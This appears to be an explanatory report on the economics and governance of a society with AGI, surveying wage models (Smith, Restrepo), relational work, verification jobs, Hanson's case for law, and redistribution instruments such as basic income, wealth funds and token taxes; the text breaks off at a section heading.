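# Whether people and more capable AI can reach a stable social balance, and who would maintain it

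## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work. In a society with AGI, machines would outperform people at most tasks, and people could no longer take for granted that anyone would pay them, that governments and companies would keep serving them, or that they would feel needed. A small field of economists, political scientists and machine-learning researchers now studies whether people and more capable AI could reach a lasting arrangement that is good for people, and who would maintain it.

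### Purpose judged by outcome

The outcome question is what AI is for, judged by the society it produces rather than by its makers' intentions. People usually find out what a technology is for by asking its makers, and an AI company will answer with a mission statement. The statement may be sincere, but it describes what the company intends, so it doesn't answer the outcome question.

This way of talking about purpose comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisations. The British management consultant Stafford Beer coined the phrase "the purpose of a system is what it does". According to Wikipedia's *The purpose of a system is what it does*, he saw no point in crediting a system with a purpose that it "constantly fails" to achieve. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, uses this idea to advise anyone studying an institution to start by assuming that its results,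 good or bad, are the ones it was designed to produce.

Taken literally, the slogan is silly, because it implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients. Reddy quotes this counterexample, from the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, but defends the slogan as a useful rule of thumb. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander (2025) accepts the weaker claim that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at some other, unstated purpose.

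The outcome question assumes even less, only that good intentions don't guarantee a good result, and not that anybody secretly wants the outcome. It is also harder to answer than Beer's version, because a hospital has years of records to examine and AGI has none. Any answer has to be a forecast based on indirect evidence from economic models, historical parallels and the behaviour of present AI systems.

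Even if every developer meant well, the resulting society could differ from what they intended, because no developer chooses it. The organisers of Foresight Institute's *After AGI* workshop ask "what connects the capabilities to the outcomes?" and call the path between them some of the least explored work in the field. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without a positive vision, society gets whatever markets and geopolitics happen to produce. A reader replied that markets may be the best route available. He argued that the fundamental theorems of welfare economics suggest that markets without failures maximise social welfare, so governments need only prevent concentration and tax harms to third parties.

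The theorems don't prove that much. Under the right conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. It can meet that standard while people who own nothing, and whose work nobody wants to buy, get almost nothing. The theorems allow for a fairer result only if somebody first redistributes what people own, which leaves open who would do that and why.

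### Four kinds of human value

People who fear that AI will make humans worthless often confuse four things: wages, bargaining power, the sense of being needed, and moral worth. A wage is the price someone pays for a person's work. Bargaining power is what a person or group can obtain by being able to refuse. It rests on leverage, meaning what one party can withhold from another, or the harm it can do, if the two fail to agree. A train drivers' strike shows how bargaining power differs from a wage, because a city can lose far more in a day without trains than it saves in drivers' pay. The sense of being needed depends on what a person's absence would mean to others. A grandfather who collects the children from school every afternoon has it, though he earns no wage and doesn't bargain over his help. Moral worth is the claim that a person's interests have on others, however useful the person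 is. A newborn baby has as much moral worth as anyone, though it earns nothing, can withhold nothing and does nobody any service.

Automation most directly threatens wages. An employer has little reason to pay a person more than the price of a machine that does the same job equally well, although economists dispute how many jobs that would cover. Workers would also lose bargaining power, since a strike that doesn't interrupt the work puts no pressure on the employer. A government can replace lost wages with a monthly payment, but this doesn't restore bargaining power, because the people who receive it have no work to withhold if the government later cuts it. They can still vote, sue or riot, and much of the disagreement among experts is about how effective those actions would be without economic power.

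People's sense of being needed is only partly at risk. A machine can take over a job that made someone feel useful, but it is less clear that it can replace a friend or that children would accept a substitute for their grandfather.

Automation can't reduce people's moral worth, because that worth never depended on their usefulness. But moral worth doesn't guarantee good treatment. For centuries, slave owners ignored the full moral worth of the people they enslaved. AI could change whether those who hold power have any reason besides moral worth to treat people well.

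Some would also weigh human welfare against the welfare of the machines. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), an economics paper, defines total welfare with a parameter, λ, for the moral standing of AI successors. At λ = 0, AI is strictly a tool, and any resources that AI agents absorb without producing value for people are a loss that policy should minimise. At λ = 1, AI systems are humanity's descendants, and human consumption may acceptably fall to zero if the AI civilisation benefits enough from the resources to make up for it. The paper suggests that people who augment themselves with computing power could come to share preferences with AI agents, which might make the choice between the two views moot. Until then, anyone who calls an outcome good has to say for whom. In this report it means good for people, a choice of measure that leaves open whether AI systems also have interests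 that matter.

### Convergence, stability and enforcement

Arrangements last for different reasons, and the word "equilibrium", which is common in this field, tends to blur them.

Convergence means that different starting points lead to the same end state. A mug of hot coffee and a glass of iced coffee left on a table overnight both end up at room temperature. Stability means recovery after a disturbance. Drivers in France keep to the right, and a tourist who pulls out of a car park on the wrong side moves over within seconds for her own safety, even when no police are around. Enforcement means that an arrangement lasts only while someone upholds it. The ambulance bay outside a hospital stays clear as long as wardens hand out fines, and fills with cars when they stop.

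The driving example also shows that more than one arrangement can be stable, since Britain's rule of keeping to the left is just as stable. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to one end state its basin of attraction. *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement of a 2025 workshop, asks whether future civilisations have several basins that differ in kind. If there is only one, early policy hardly matters in the long run unless somebody keeps enforcing a different arrangement. If there are several, a modest intervention at the right moment could determine which one society ends up in.

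A stable arrangement can still be a bad one. A tyranny, for example, can recover very well from disturbances. Lock-in, where institutions or values become extremely hard to change for a very long time, is dangerous because it is so durable.

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright used the term "passive reproduction" for how a capitalist society keeps going without anyone in particular defending it. Ulex Project's *Elements of a Theory of Transformation* (2021) summarises him as saying that this is a by-product of people's daily activities, which mesh in "a kind of self-sustaining equilibrium". People turn up for work because they need the pay, and employers pay them because they need the work. AGI could end employers' need for that work. Some of what is good for people in the present order may therefore persist today because everyone involved benefits from going along with it, as French drivers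 do by keeping right, but persist after AGI, if at all, only because someone enforces it, as with the rule that keeps an ambulance bay clear.

That is why the question of who does the enforcing comes up so often. From here on, a stable balance means a social arrangement that leaves people at least as well off as they were before AI and that either recovers from disturbances or has reliable enforcement. The maintainer is the state, company, public, international body or AI system that enforces or repairs it.

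### Three tests

Any proposed arrangement faces three tests. Can society reach it from here? Does it last, either on its own or with a maintainer? And do people stay better off than they were before AI (the pre-AI baseline)?

In *Compass Points*, Wright uses a similar set of tests to judge alternatives to capitalism, asking whether each is desirable, viable and achievable. He nests the criteria, since not everything desirable is viable and not everything viable is achievable. In practice, an arrangement can pass some of these tests and fail others. A treaty that shared the profits of AI equally among everyone alive might leave most people richer and might last, but nobody has shown how to get the necessary governments and companies to sign it. Present institutions are achievable, since they already exist, but they might not last.

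The pre-AI baseline can't be income alone, because a person with twice the money and no say over the laws she lives under may well be worse off. It can't be an average either, because an average could rise while a minority lost everything. The baseline is also low. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill separates surviving from flourishing. He reports views close to a chance above 80% that humanity survives this century, and an expectation that, if it does, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. An arrangement could meet the baseline and still waste most of what was possible. But a low baseline is useful because people who could never agree on an ideal society can often agree that somebody has lost something.

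### From Keynes to the Post-AGI workshops

The worry about life after work is much older than AI. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a century. He used the term "technological unemployment" for what happens when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he thought it was a passing phase. He had tried out the argument on several small societies in 1928, and he published it in October 1930, when Britain was deep in a slump.

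Keynes worried less about temporary unemployment from new technology than about what would follow it. He argued that evolution had shaped people to struggle for subsistence, so solving the economic problem would deprive mankind "of its traditional purpose", and he feared a general nervous breakdown. His evidence was the idle rich of his day, who already had leisure and, he thought, had mostly failed at it. As a stopgap, he suggested sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

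Keynes foresaw that paid work would shrink and dreaded the loss of being needed, but he said almost nothing about bargaining power. He wrote that the money-makers "may carry all of us along with them", but did not ask why people with no work to sell would get a share of the abundance. He listed four things that would determine how fast abundance arrived: control of population, the avoidance of wars and civil dissensions, a willingness to leave scientific matters to science, and the rate at which capital accumulates. He did not include who would own the capital.

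Keynes's forecast has fared badly at about that point. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and most of the productivity gains since then have gone to the well-off. The economist Kaushik Basu, who reread the essay with AI in mind for Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, also calls the prediction far off the mark. Distribution may not be the whole explanation. Keynes distinguished absolute needs from the desire to feel superior to others, which he allowed might be insatiable, and people may have kept working to stay ahead of one another.

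The missing question about power became prominent in a series of workshops that began in 2025. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto organised the first with Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit. It took place on 14 July 2025 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, according to Schaeffer's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025). In the announcement, the organisers asked what role would be left for people once AGI had arrived, and which of the good equilibria, "if any", would be stable.

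In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory" in which human interests are respected after AGI. He didn't think doom was obvious, but the best plan still seemed to him to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He also feared that the workshop would make it look as if experts had the problem under control.

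This is one organiser's verdict on a single day, and the format probably contributed to it. Apart from two keynotes, the recordings listed in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* run from five to thirteen minutes each, and Duvenaud regretted not pressing the speakers for more precise hypotheses. Researchers will have produced few detailed trajectories if nobody has asked for them. Still, he had gathered a good share of the people who work on the problem, and he would have had good reason to publicise a convincing answer if one of them had offered one.

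The next meeting, in San Diego on 3 December 2025, started from the assumption that advanced AI will be transformative and that people will be able to control or align it. Alignment here means how much weight an AI system's behaviour gives to what people want or need. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists, among the organisers' questions, what could redistribute economic power in a politically stable way. The published results include individual talks, such as the transcript of *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026), on whether human values might survive competition among many AIs.

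A third workshop was scheduled for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. In its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers were blunter about politics and asked how political systems could adapt to a world where humans are "no longer necessary". The announcement is still the newest entry under Duvenaud's name on LessWrong, the forum where the organisers post their news, and no account of the meeting's conclusions appears there.

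Those who do propose an answer hold, broadly, one of four views. Some expect people to keep paid roles even beside more capable machines, which would preserve wages and much of the present order. Others accept the loss of wages and hold that income from ownership or the state, secured by law, can replace them. A more pessimistic group argues that institutions have served people largely because they needed people, so human influence would decline as that need did, without a sudden takeover. They call this gradual disempowerment. And some believe that no human institution could hold far more capable AI to an agreement for long, so the balance would depend on AI that itself cares about people.

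## The view that people will keep paid roles

Some economists expect people to keep earning wages after AI outperforms them at every task. Their main argument is comparative advantage, a two-hundred-year-old theory that economists first used to explain why a country that is worse than others at making everything can still sell things abroad.

### Comparative advantage

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Smith (2024), is the best-known application of comparative advantage to AI. Smith grants that AI may one day beat people at everything, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's. A person has an absolute advantage at a task if she does it better than others, and a comparative advantage if she gives up less than others by doing it. Smith borrows a textbook example in which a venture capitalist types faster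 than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

Smith applies the same logic to AI with two tasks. In the example, a gigaflop of compute (computing capacity) produces $1,000 of value when AI uses it for an hour's medical appointment and $2,000 when AI uses it for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Smith says only that she would produce much less at anything else, so we assume $50 for engineering. With one gigaflop and one doctor, having the AI see patients while the doctor does engineering produces $1,050. Swapping them produces $2,200. The AI is five times as good as she is at medicine but forty times as good at engineering, so she should see the patients.

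This works only because compute is scarce. If there were enough AI for every task, nobody would have to choose between using it in a clinic and using it in an engineering office. Some of Smith's readers told him that compute would become too cheap for the choice to matter. He replied that this could not happen however abundant compute became, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, and using it for appointments would mean giving up more of that value.

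But his figures wrongly keep engineering at $2,000 however much of it AI does. Suppose AI finishes the best engineering projects and the next one is worth only $900. The next gigaflop then goes to the clinic, where it competes with the doctor. She does a fifth as much in an hour as a gigaflop does, so no hospital will pay her more than a fifth of a gigaflop's price. She can earn up to $180 an hour if a gigaflop rents for $900, but only $2 if it rents for $10. Comparative advantage guarantees that she can find paid work, but not that it will pay enough to live on.

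In a reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Newman argues more broadly that the theory of comparative advantage, like most models, relies on simplifying assumptions that break down in a world too different from the one it was meant for. It also assumes that the stronger party will trade with the weaker one rather than take what it wants.

Smith makes an exception for energy. A shortage of compute limits only AI, but people need energy too. If energy were the only limit on making more compute, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. He gives two precedents in which markets sent local resources to rich buyers far away: the farms that use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and the cash crops that may have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s. He doubts that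 AI will have this effect, partly because chip factories are so expensive that energy is unlikely to be the only limit, and partly because he expects governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he put more weight on the exception and called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. With such laws, the government would maintain the balance, and good jobs would depend on its willingness to restrain the most productive industry in its economy.

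### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) presents a model that goes further than comparative advantage by also predicting how high wages would be. In the model, the amount of each kind of work completed is X = L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is the compute used for that work, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. If α is 5, it takes five units of compute to do what a person does in one unit of time.

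Restrepo assumes that, with AGI, a finite amount of compute can replace a person at any kind of work, and that total compute grows without limit. He includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and work that seems to need a human touch. People may prefer a human therapist to an equally good AI, but he doubts that they would insist on a human if the AI knew them perfectly, never tired and matched a whole team of the world's best therapists.

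He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is work the economy can't keep growing without. If its supply stays fixed while output grows without limit, its value also rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its value doesn't rise without limit. His examples are crafts, literature, hospitality and customer support, and he suggests that academic economics may belong with them.

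AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that AI and people should specialise. Restrepo answers with an example in the slides for the paper. If AI bakes all the bread and people make all the wine, adding compute produces more bread but no more wine. Another loaf soon becomes worth very little compared with another bottle, so it makes sense to move some of the compute into winemaking. Only supplementary work can stay exclusively human, because the economy can grow without more of it.

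Before AGI, people and compute multiply each other's output, as when a faster computer makes an engineer more productive. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, their contributions add together instead. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is Y = A(Q + H), where Q is the amount of compute, H is all human labour, measured by the compute needed to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of compute. An hour of work is then worth the compute it saves, so wages settle at the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than that, because if they earned more, automating their work would be profitable.

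The labour share is the fraction of national income that people earn by working. To see what happens to it, suppose that one unit of compute could replace all human labour and each unit produces $100 of output.

| Units of compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 9 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 99 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Output grows fiftyfold while wages stay the same. Even the first row is some way off by Restrepo's estimates. He puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the brains of eight billion people still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the machines. But he cites an estimate that compute could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run, and at that level the labour share would be practically zero.

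The price of compute also settles, at A, rather than continuing to climb as Smith expects. The price can climb in a second version of the model, where AI also does scientific research and technology keeps improving. The formula for output in that version implies that wages would rise with technology. But wages would rise more slowly than output, which also gains from the growing stock of compute, so the labour share would still go to zero.

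Total wages in Restrepo's model also never fall below their level before AGI. He reasons that workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they stay where they are in an efficient economy, they must be producing at least as much there. He admits that this reasoning fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Smith makes the same exception, though Restrepo thinks AGI would also expand the supply of those resources.

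The result applies to workers as a group, and some of them could still lose badly along the way. If compute limits automation, AI takes over tasks gradually and people have time to move to other work. If AI's abilities are the limit, each breakthrough can cut some people's pay overnight, while those whose work AI can't yet do earn a temporary premium. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, compares this premium to current pay in data-centre construction, which is about 32% higher than on other building projects. Once AI can do every task that a group of workers can do, their premium disappears and their wage falls to the price of the compute that would replace them.

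### Objections to the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo's paper in *Discussion*, accept that AGI could separate growth from human labour, but they are much less sure that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, but workers today already live with partial automation, and the discussants see no guarantee that moving to full automation would raise their pay. They point to evidence that wages fall when automation takes over the most expert parts of people's jobs. They also doubt that workers would receive the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI turned their wealth into overwhelming political power.

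Some of the discussants' other objections suggest that people could keep some paid work. They find it hard to imagine compute replacing an athlete, because spectators come to watch human struggle. They also question the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which twice as much of every kind of work yields twice as much value. As people get richer, they shift their spending towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment rather than buying twice as much of everything, and some may want satisfying work for its own sake. But the discussants concede that the economy could grow without limit even if AI never learned to do every human task, so people may keep some jobs while labour's share of income still falls.

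They also question whether compute will keep growing so fast. The price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Those figures end before the boom in AI chips. According to Thompson and colleagues, AI chips kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. They also cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision can already do. It found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

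People may keep some essential work if compute stops growing. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, makes this case for physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find effortless, take far more computation than logic or mathematics. Bara shows that people would keep a positive share of income if some physical bottleneck were impossible to automate, or if compute levelled off before there was enough to automate it.

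Bara's own numerical example is less encouraging. He assumes that physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work and that compute grows by about 22% a year. AI takes over the cognitive work after about 12 years, and the labour share falls to a half. After about 92 years it takes over the physical work too, and the share falls to zero. If compute doubled every year instead, the share would reach zero after about 27 years. Restrepo's model already allows some work to need far more compute than other work, and Bara's example confirms that this only delays the result. Preventing it requires a hard limit on total compute or on what machines can do. Still, a delay of 92 years would outlast the career of anyone now in work.

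### New tasks and complementary AI

Automation has taken over people's tasks for centuries, but new tasks have kept appearing, so people have not run out of work. Smith notes that nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950. He adds that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

Restrepo and the economist Daron Acemoglu published a model of this process in 2018. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes it as a race between automation, which displaces workers from some tasks, and the creation of new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage. In the model, wages depend on which is faster. Restrepo helped build both the hopeful model and the bleak one, which differ mainly in what they assume machines can do. New tasks protect wages if people do them better or more cheaply for a while. AGI, by definition, could do a new task almost as soon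 as someone thought of it, and the price of compute would then cap the pay for that task as well.

Developers also have some choice about what kind of AI they build. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has long argued that they should aim for AI that complements people rather than AI that imitates them. Two of his studies, both reviewed in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, suggest that this choice already matters. In one, AI assistance helped less-skilled workers the most. In the other, young people lost jobs mainly in occupations where firms used AI to replace work, while employment held steady or grew where AI supported workers' judgement.

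It is harder to see how design could keep people in work after AGI. A tool complements its user only while the user adds something the tool lacks. Once AI can do the whole job, a company that keeps a person in it is paying someone it doesn't need, and its competitors may not do the same.

### Work that people want from people

Some people may keep paid work simply because customers prefer a person to a machine. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where part of a service's value comes from having a person provide it. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and childcare workers as well as artists. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began to hire more baristas per shop.

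Imas starts his argument from the history of farming. About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines made food cheap, and because people can eat only so much, they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites research that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to people wanting different things as they get richer, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. He expects that if AI makes manufactured goods cheap, people will spend more of their income on human attention.

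Imas also has experimental evidence. He and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, picked at random, couldn't buy it. The product was the same and the buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In a second study, which Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid on art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist but only 21% to one by AI. He concludes that people see AI's products as endlessly reproducible, even when only one copy exists.

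Art prints are a favourable case, because buyers of art care who made it. Someone who pays extra for a human artist's print may not care who processes her insurance claim. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Patel, Imas acknowledged that economists lack the data to tell which jobs are relational. To find out, they would have to ask people how much extra they would pay for a human to do one part of a service, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis after AI has done the rest.

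Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch who was on the same programme, expects human services to remain a negligible part of the economy. He imagined a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict how people would spend their money in a richer, more automated world. The Mongolian might have expected people to run out of uses for yurts, yoghurt and horses, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. AI could invent new products even faster. Patel pointed out another problem. People who earn money by serving one another will spend some of it on machine-made goods, but the machines won't buy human services in return.

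Restrepo raises a similar doubt in his slides, writing that even if everyone valued some art or sport infinitely, it would "only sustain growing wages for a select few". Imas himself expects that the labour share may well fall, but not to zero, and says his argument works best for rich countries. If the owners of compute receive most of the income within a country, they will account for much of the demand for human services, and many jobs will depend on what they like.

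### Checking and answering for AI's work

People could also earn a living by telling AI what to do and taking responsibility for the result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* opposes Restrepo's conclusion on this point, arguing that an economy full of AI agents will run short of trustworthy checking long before it runs short of intelligence. It proposes three roles for people: verifying and insuring AI's work, settling conflicts between values, and working on problems so new that nobody has useful data about them.

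The argument compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking the work. Automation gets cheaper as compute and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking depends on the checker's wage and experience, and on how long a mistake takes to show up. A programming error may show up within milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years. When automation is cheap and checking is expensive, a company can gain by using AI's work unchecked while others bear much of the damage if it goes wrong.

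Many companies now keep a human in the loop: AI does the work and a person checks it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this arrangement unstable because it erodes the expertise it depends on. Junior staff used to learn by doing routine work, and when AI does that work, fewer of them become experts. In the paper's simplest model, halving the amount of practice eventually halves the stock of experience, which doubles the cost of checking if wages stay the same. Each time an expert corrects AI, the correction can also become training data for a system that needs the expert less. An expert could refuse to help, but a competitor would probably take the money.

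Companies could also use AI to check AI's work. The paper warns that two similar systems are likely to share blind spots, so the checker would approve mistakes it should catch. The model assumes how serious this problem would be rather than measuring it, and checkers that differ enough from the systems they check might do much better. Such checkers would make AI's work safer, but they would also remove another job for people.

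The paper proposes slowing the decline with simulated practice for juniors, tools that make AI's behaviour easier to inspect, and laws that make companies pay for the harm their AI causes. Such laws could keep people employed to answer for AI's work even after they are no longer employed to check it. For example, a country could require a doctor's signature on every prescription, however good AI became at prescribing. The doctor would then be paid because the law required her signature, and her job would depend on that law staying in force.

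### The horse comparison

Sceptics often answer this argument by pointing to horses. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but this didn't save their jobs once engines could pull more cheaply. Smith takes the comparison seriously. He notes that feed was getting cheaper, but stables took up valuable city land and horses needed a lot of human care. Their work was still worth something, but no longer enough to cover the cost of keeping them.

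People have several advantages over horses. They can learn new trades, and customers sometimes want a person for the person's own sake. Imas considers the second advantage decisive. Carriage passengers only wanted to arrive, so an engine served them as well as a horse, whereas replacing a therapist with a machine may make the service worth less. He concedes that his argument fails if too few jobs are like the therapist's. Horses also kept the work that people enjoyed for its own sake, such as racing and riding, but that work needed far fewer horses.

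Unlike the horses that cars replaced, people can also own shares in the machines that replace them and vote for governments that protect them. Those differences may matter most, but they don't depend on how well people do a job.

### A wage without bargaining power

At most, this view implies that people will earn a positive wage. That wage might be good if compute stays scarce, customers want human service, or technology keeps raising the value of an hour's work. But it can also be too low to live on, and even a good wage may not grow as fast as the economy. In Restrepo's model, people's share of total income goes to zero although they never stop working.

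Such a wage would not give them much bargaining power either, because strikes would matter less as compute grew. If half of all workers went on strike, output would fall by a quarter in the first row of the table above and by 0.5% in the last. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed". To get more than the cost of replacing them, people would have to own some of the compute or live under a government that shared out the income from it.

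## The view that income and law can replace work

Some people who expect wages to collapse after AGI think everyone could live as retired people do now, as long as each person owns enough, or receives enough by right, and the law is still enforced. Retired people live on savings and pensions instead of wages, and the courts protect their property even though they can no longer go on strike.

### Hanson's case for law

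The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in *Prefer Law To Values*, just after attending a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots, his word for AI of all kinds, must have the right values. Hanson thought they had missed the bigger picture. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. People would want low prices, little crime and neighbours who needed their skills, and hardly anyone would choose by consulting a survey of the inhabitants' values. Someone choosing a country to retire to would care less about whether her skills were needed, but just as much about prices and crime.

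Hanson argues that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be as capable and law-abiding as possible, because such robots make the best trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people would be like retirees abroad, who have little to sell and badly need neighbours who respect their property. He thinks the world would then be so rich that people's "retirement income" would buy them a comfortable place in it, though not a central one.

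Hanson's hopes depend on robots using the same law among themselves as they use with people. An English pensioner in Spain is safe partly because her Spanish neighbours rely on the same police and courts to protect their own houses. If foreigners had a separate court, the neighbours would lose nothing if it closed. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently, as long as they are similar enough to use the same methods.

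One of Hanson's readers objected that such a law would also have to stop anyone from centralising power, because elites have usually used their power to cheat. Another reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, points out that people would gain far more from an AI that wanted them to be happy than from one that only traded with them. But if nobody knows how to build such an AI, people will still need the law.

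A more practical problem is that most people, unlike retirees abroad, don't have enough savings to live on, so somebody would have to provide the retirement income Hanson describes. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. These figures come from a 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, which Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka cite in their survey of ways to share the proceeds of AI, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026).

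### Who pays and who controls the money

Growiec and colleagues use a simple model of production, Y = F(K, G(H, AI)). Output (Y) requires both physical capital (K), which includes computers and robots, and thinking, which people (H) or AI software can supply. As in Restrepo's model, people's share of income falls towards zero once software can do all the essential thinking. The software's share also falls towards zero, because companies can copy software onto any suitable machine. The machines then become the scarce input, and almost all income goes to their owners. A policy can therefore reduce inequality in the long run only if it changes who owns the machines or who receives the income they earn.

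Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. No country has permanently adopted it. Growiec and colleagues show that who pays for it matters more than who receives it. Suppose one person earns $10,000 a year and another earns $90,000. If both receive $12,000, the gap between them is still $80,000, although the ratio of their incomes falls from nine to less than five. Only the tax that funds the payment can narrow the gap. A government would also have to keep raising the payment as the economy grew, or it would soon be very small compared with other income.

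A government could fund the payment by taxing income from capital. Suppose the machines earn $100, of which one person receives $90 and another $10. A 50% tax, shared equally, leaves them with $70 and $30. They would get the same amounts if a public fund owned half of every machine and paid equal dividends. Economists call this arrangement universal basic capital.

The two arrangements give people the same income but create different incentives. Under the tax, the rich owner still owns 90% of the machines, so every year he has a reason to hide his profits, move them abroad or lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than his profits. Under the fund, the public owns its half, and the dividend rises with profits without a vote. Growiec and colleagues therefore suspect that the fund would last longer. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their shares, or ownership would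 become concentrated again.

Growiec and colleagues also describe several ways to set up such a scheme. In one, large companies would give part of their stock to a public fund. Each company's contribution would depend on its sales in the country, so it couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters abroad. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood see broad ownership of AI companies as a form of insurance, since nobody knows how AI will develop. If AI takes over little work, people still have their wages, and if it takes over a lot, their shares should be worth more.

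A government could also charge companies before they build anything. In a plan by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, countries would agree to cap the production of compute and robots, sell tradable permits to the highest bidders, and pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". A charge before construction is harder to dodge than a tax on later profits. But the plan requires countries to agree on the cap and inspect one another's factories.

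Taxes on the use of AI are easier to introduce, because AI companies already meter it. They usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge on customers' bills. The tax would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to make something else. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so a country with no AI companies or data centres could still collect it.

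AI companies would have a reason to under-report tokens, so Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud companies that run the models check the count against their own records. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard amount for the type of model, and as a last resort it would make the AI company open its systems to auditors. They concede that only the audits would work today, because nobody has solved the technical problems with the other two methods. A company that ran a free model on its own computers would avoid the tax, unless governments kept a register of advanced chips. Powerful countries might also retaliate, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues hope a coalition of countries could resist such pressure.

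Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because engineers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computation, which would cut revenue from a computation tax. But their token tax is a percentage of the bill, so its revenue would also fall if competition forced AI companies to pass these savings on to customers. Growiec and colleagues conclude that in the long run software's share of income goes to zero, and so does the value of the tax. Irwin and colleagues intend their tax for the period before AI runs most of the economy, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Korinek and Lockwood similarly argue that consumption taxes in general work well during the transition but could fail later, if AI used much of what the economy produced for purposes other than human consumption.

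| Instrument | Who pays | Who controls the money | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income from a tax on capital | Owners of companies and machines | The legislature | A budget vote, tax avoidance or capital flight |
| Public wealth fund | Companies that hand over stock, or taxpayers if the state buys it | The fund's managers and the government that appoints them | A government that spends or sells the fund |
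| Personal shares in AI firms or compute | Existing shareholders, who own less | Company managers until they pay a dividend, then each person | Permission to sell, new share issues or withheld dividends |
| Permits to build compute | Companies that build it | The state that sells the permits | A broken treaty or secret construction |
| Tax on AI use | AI companies, and customers through higher prices | The government of the customer's country | Private models, foreign retaliation or falling AI prices |

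### The cost of a global income floor

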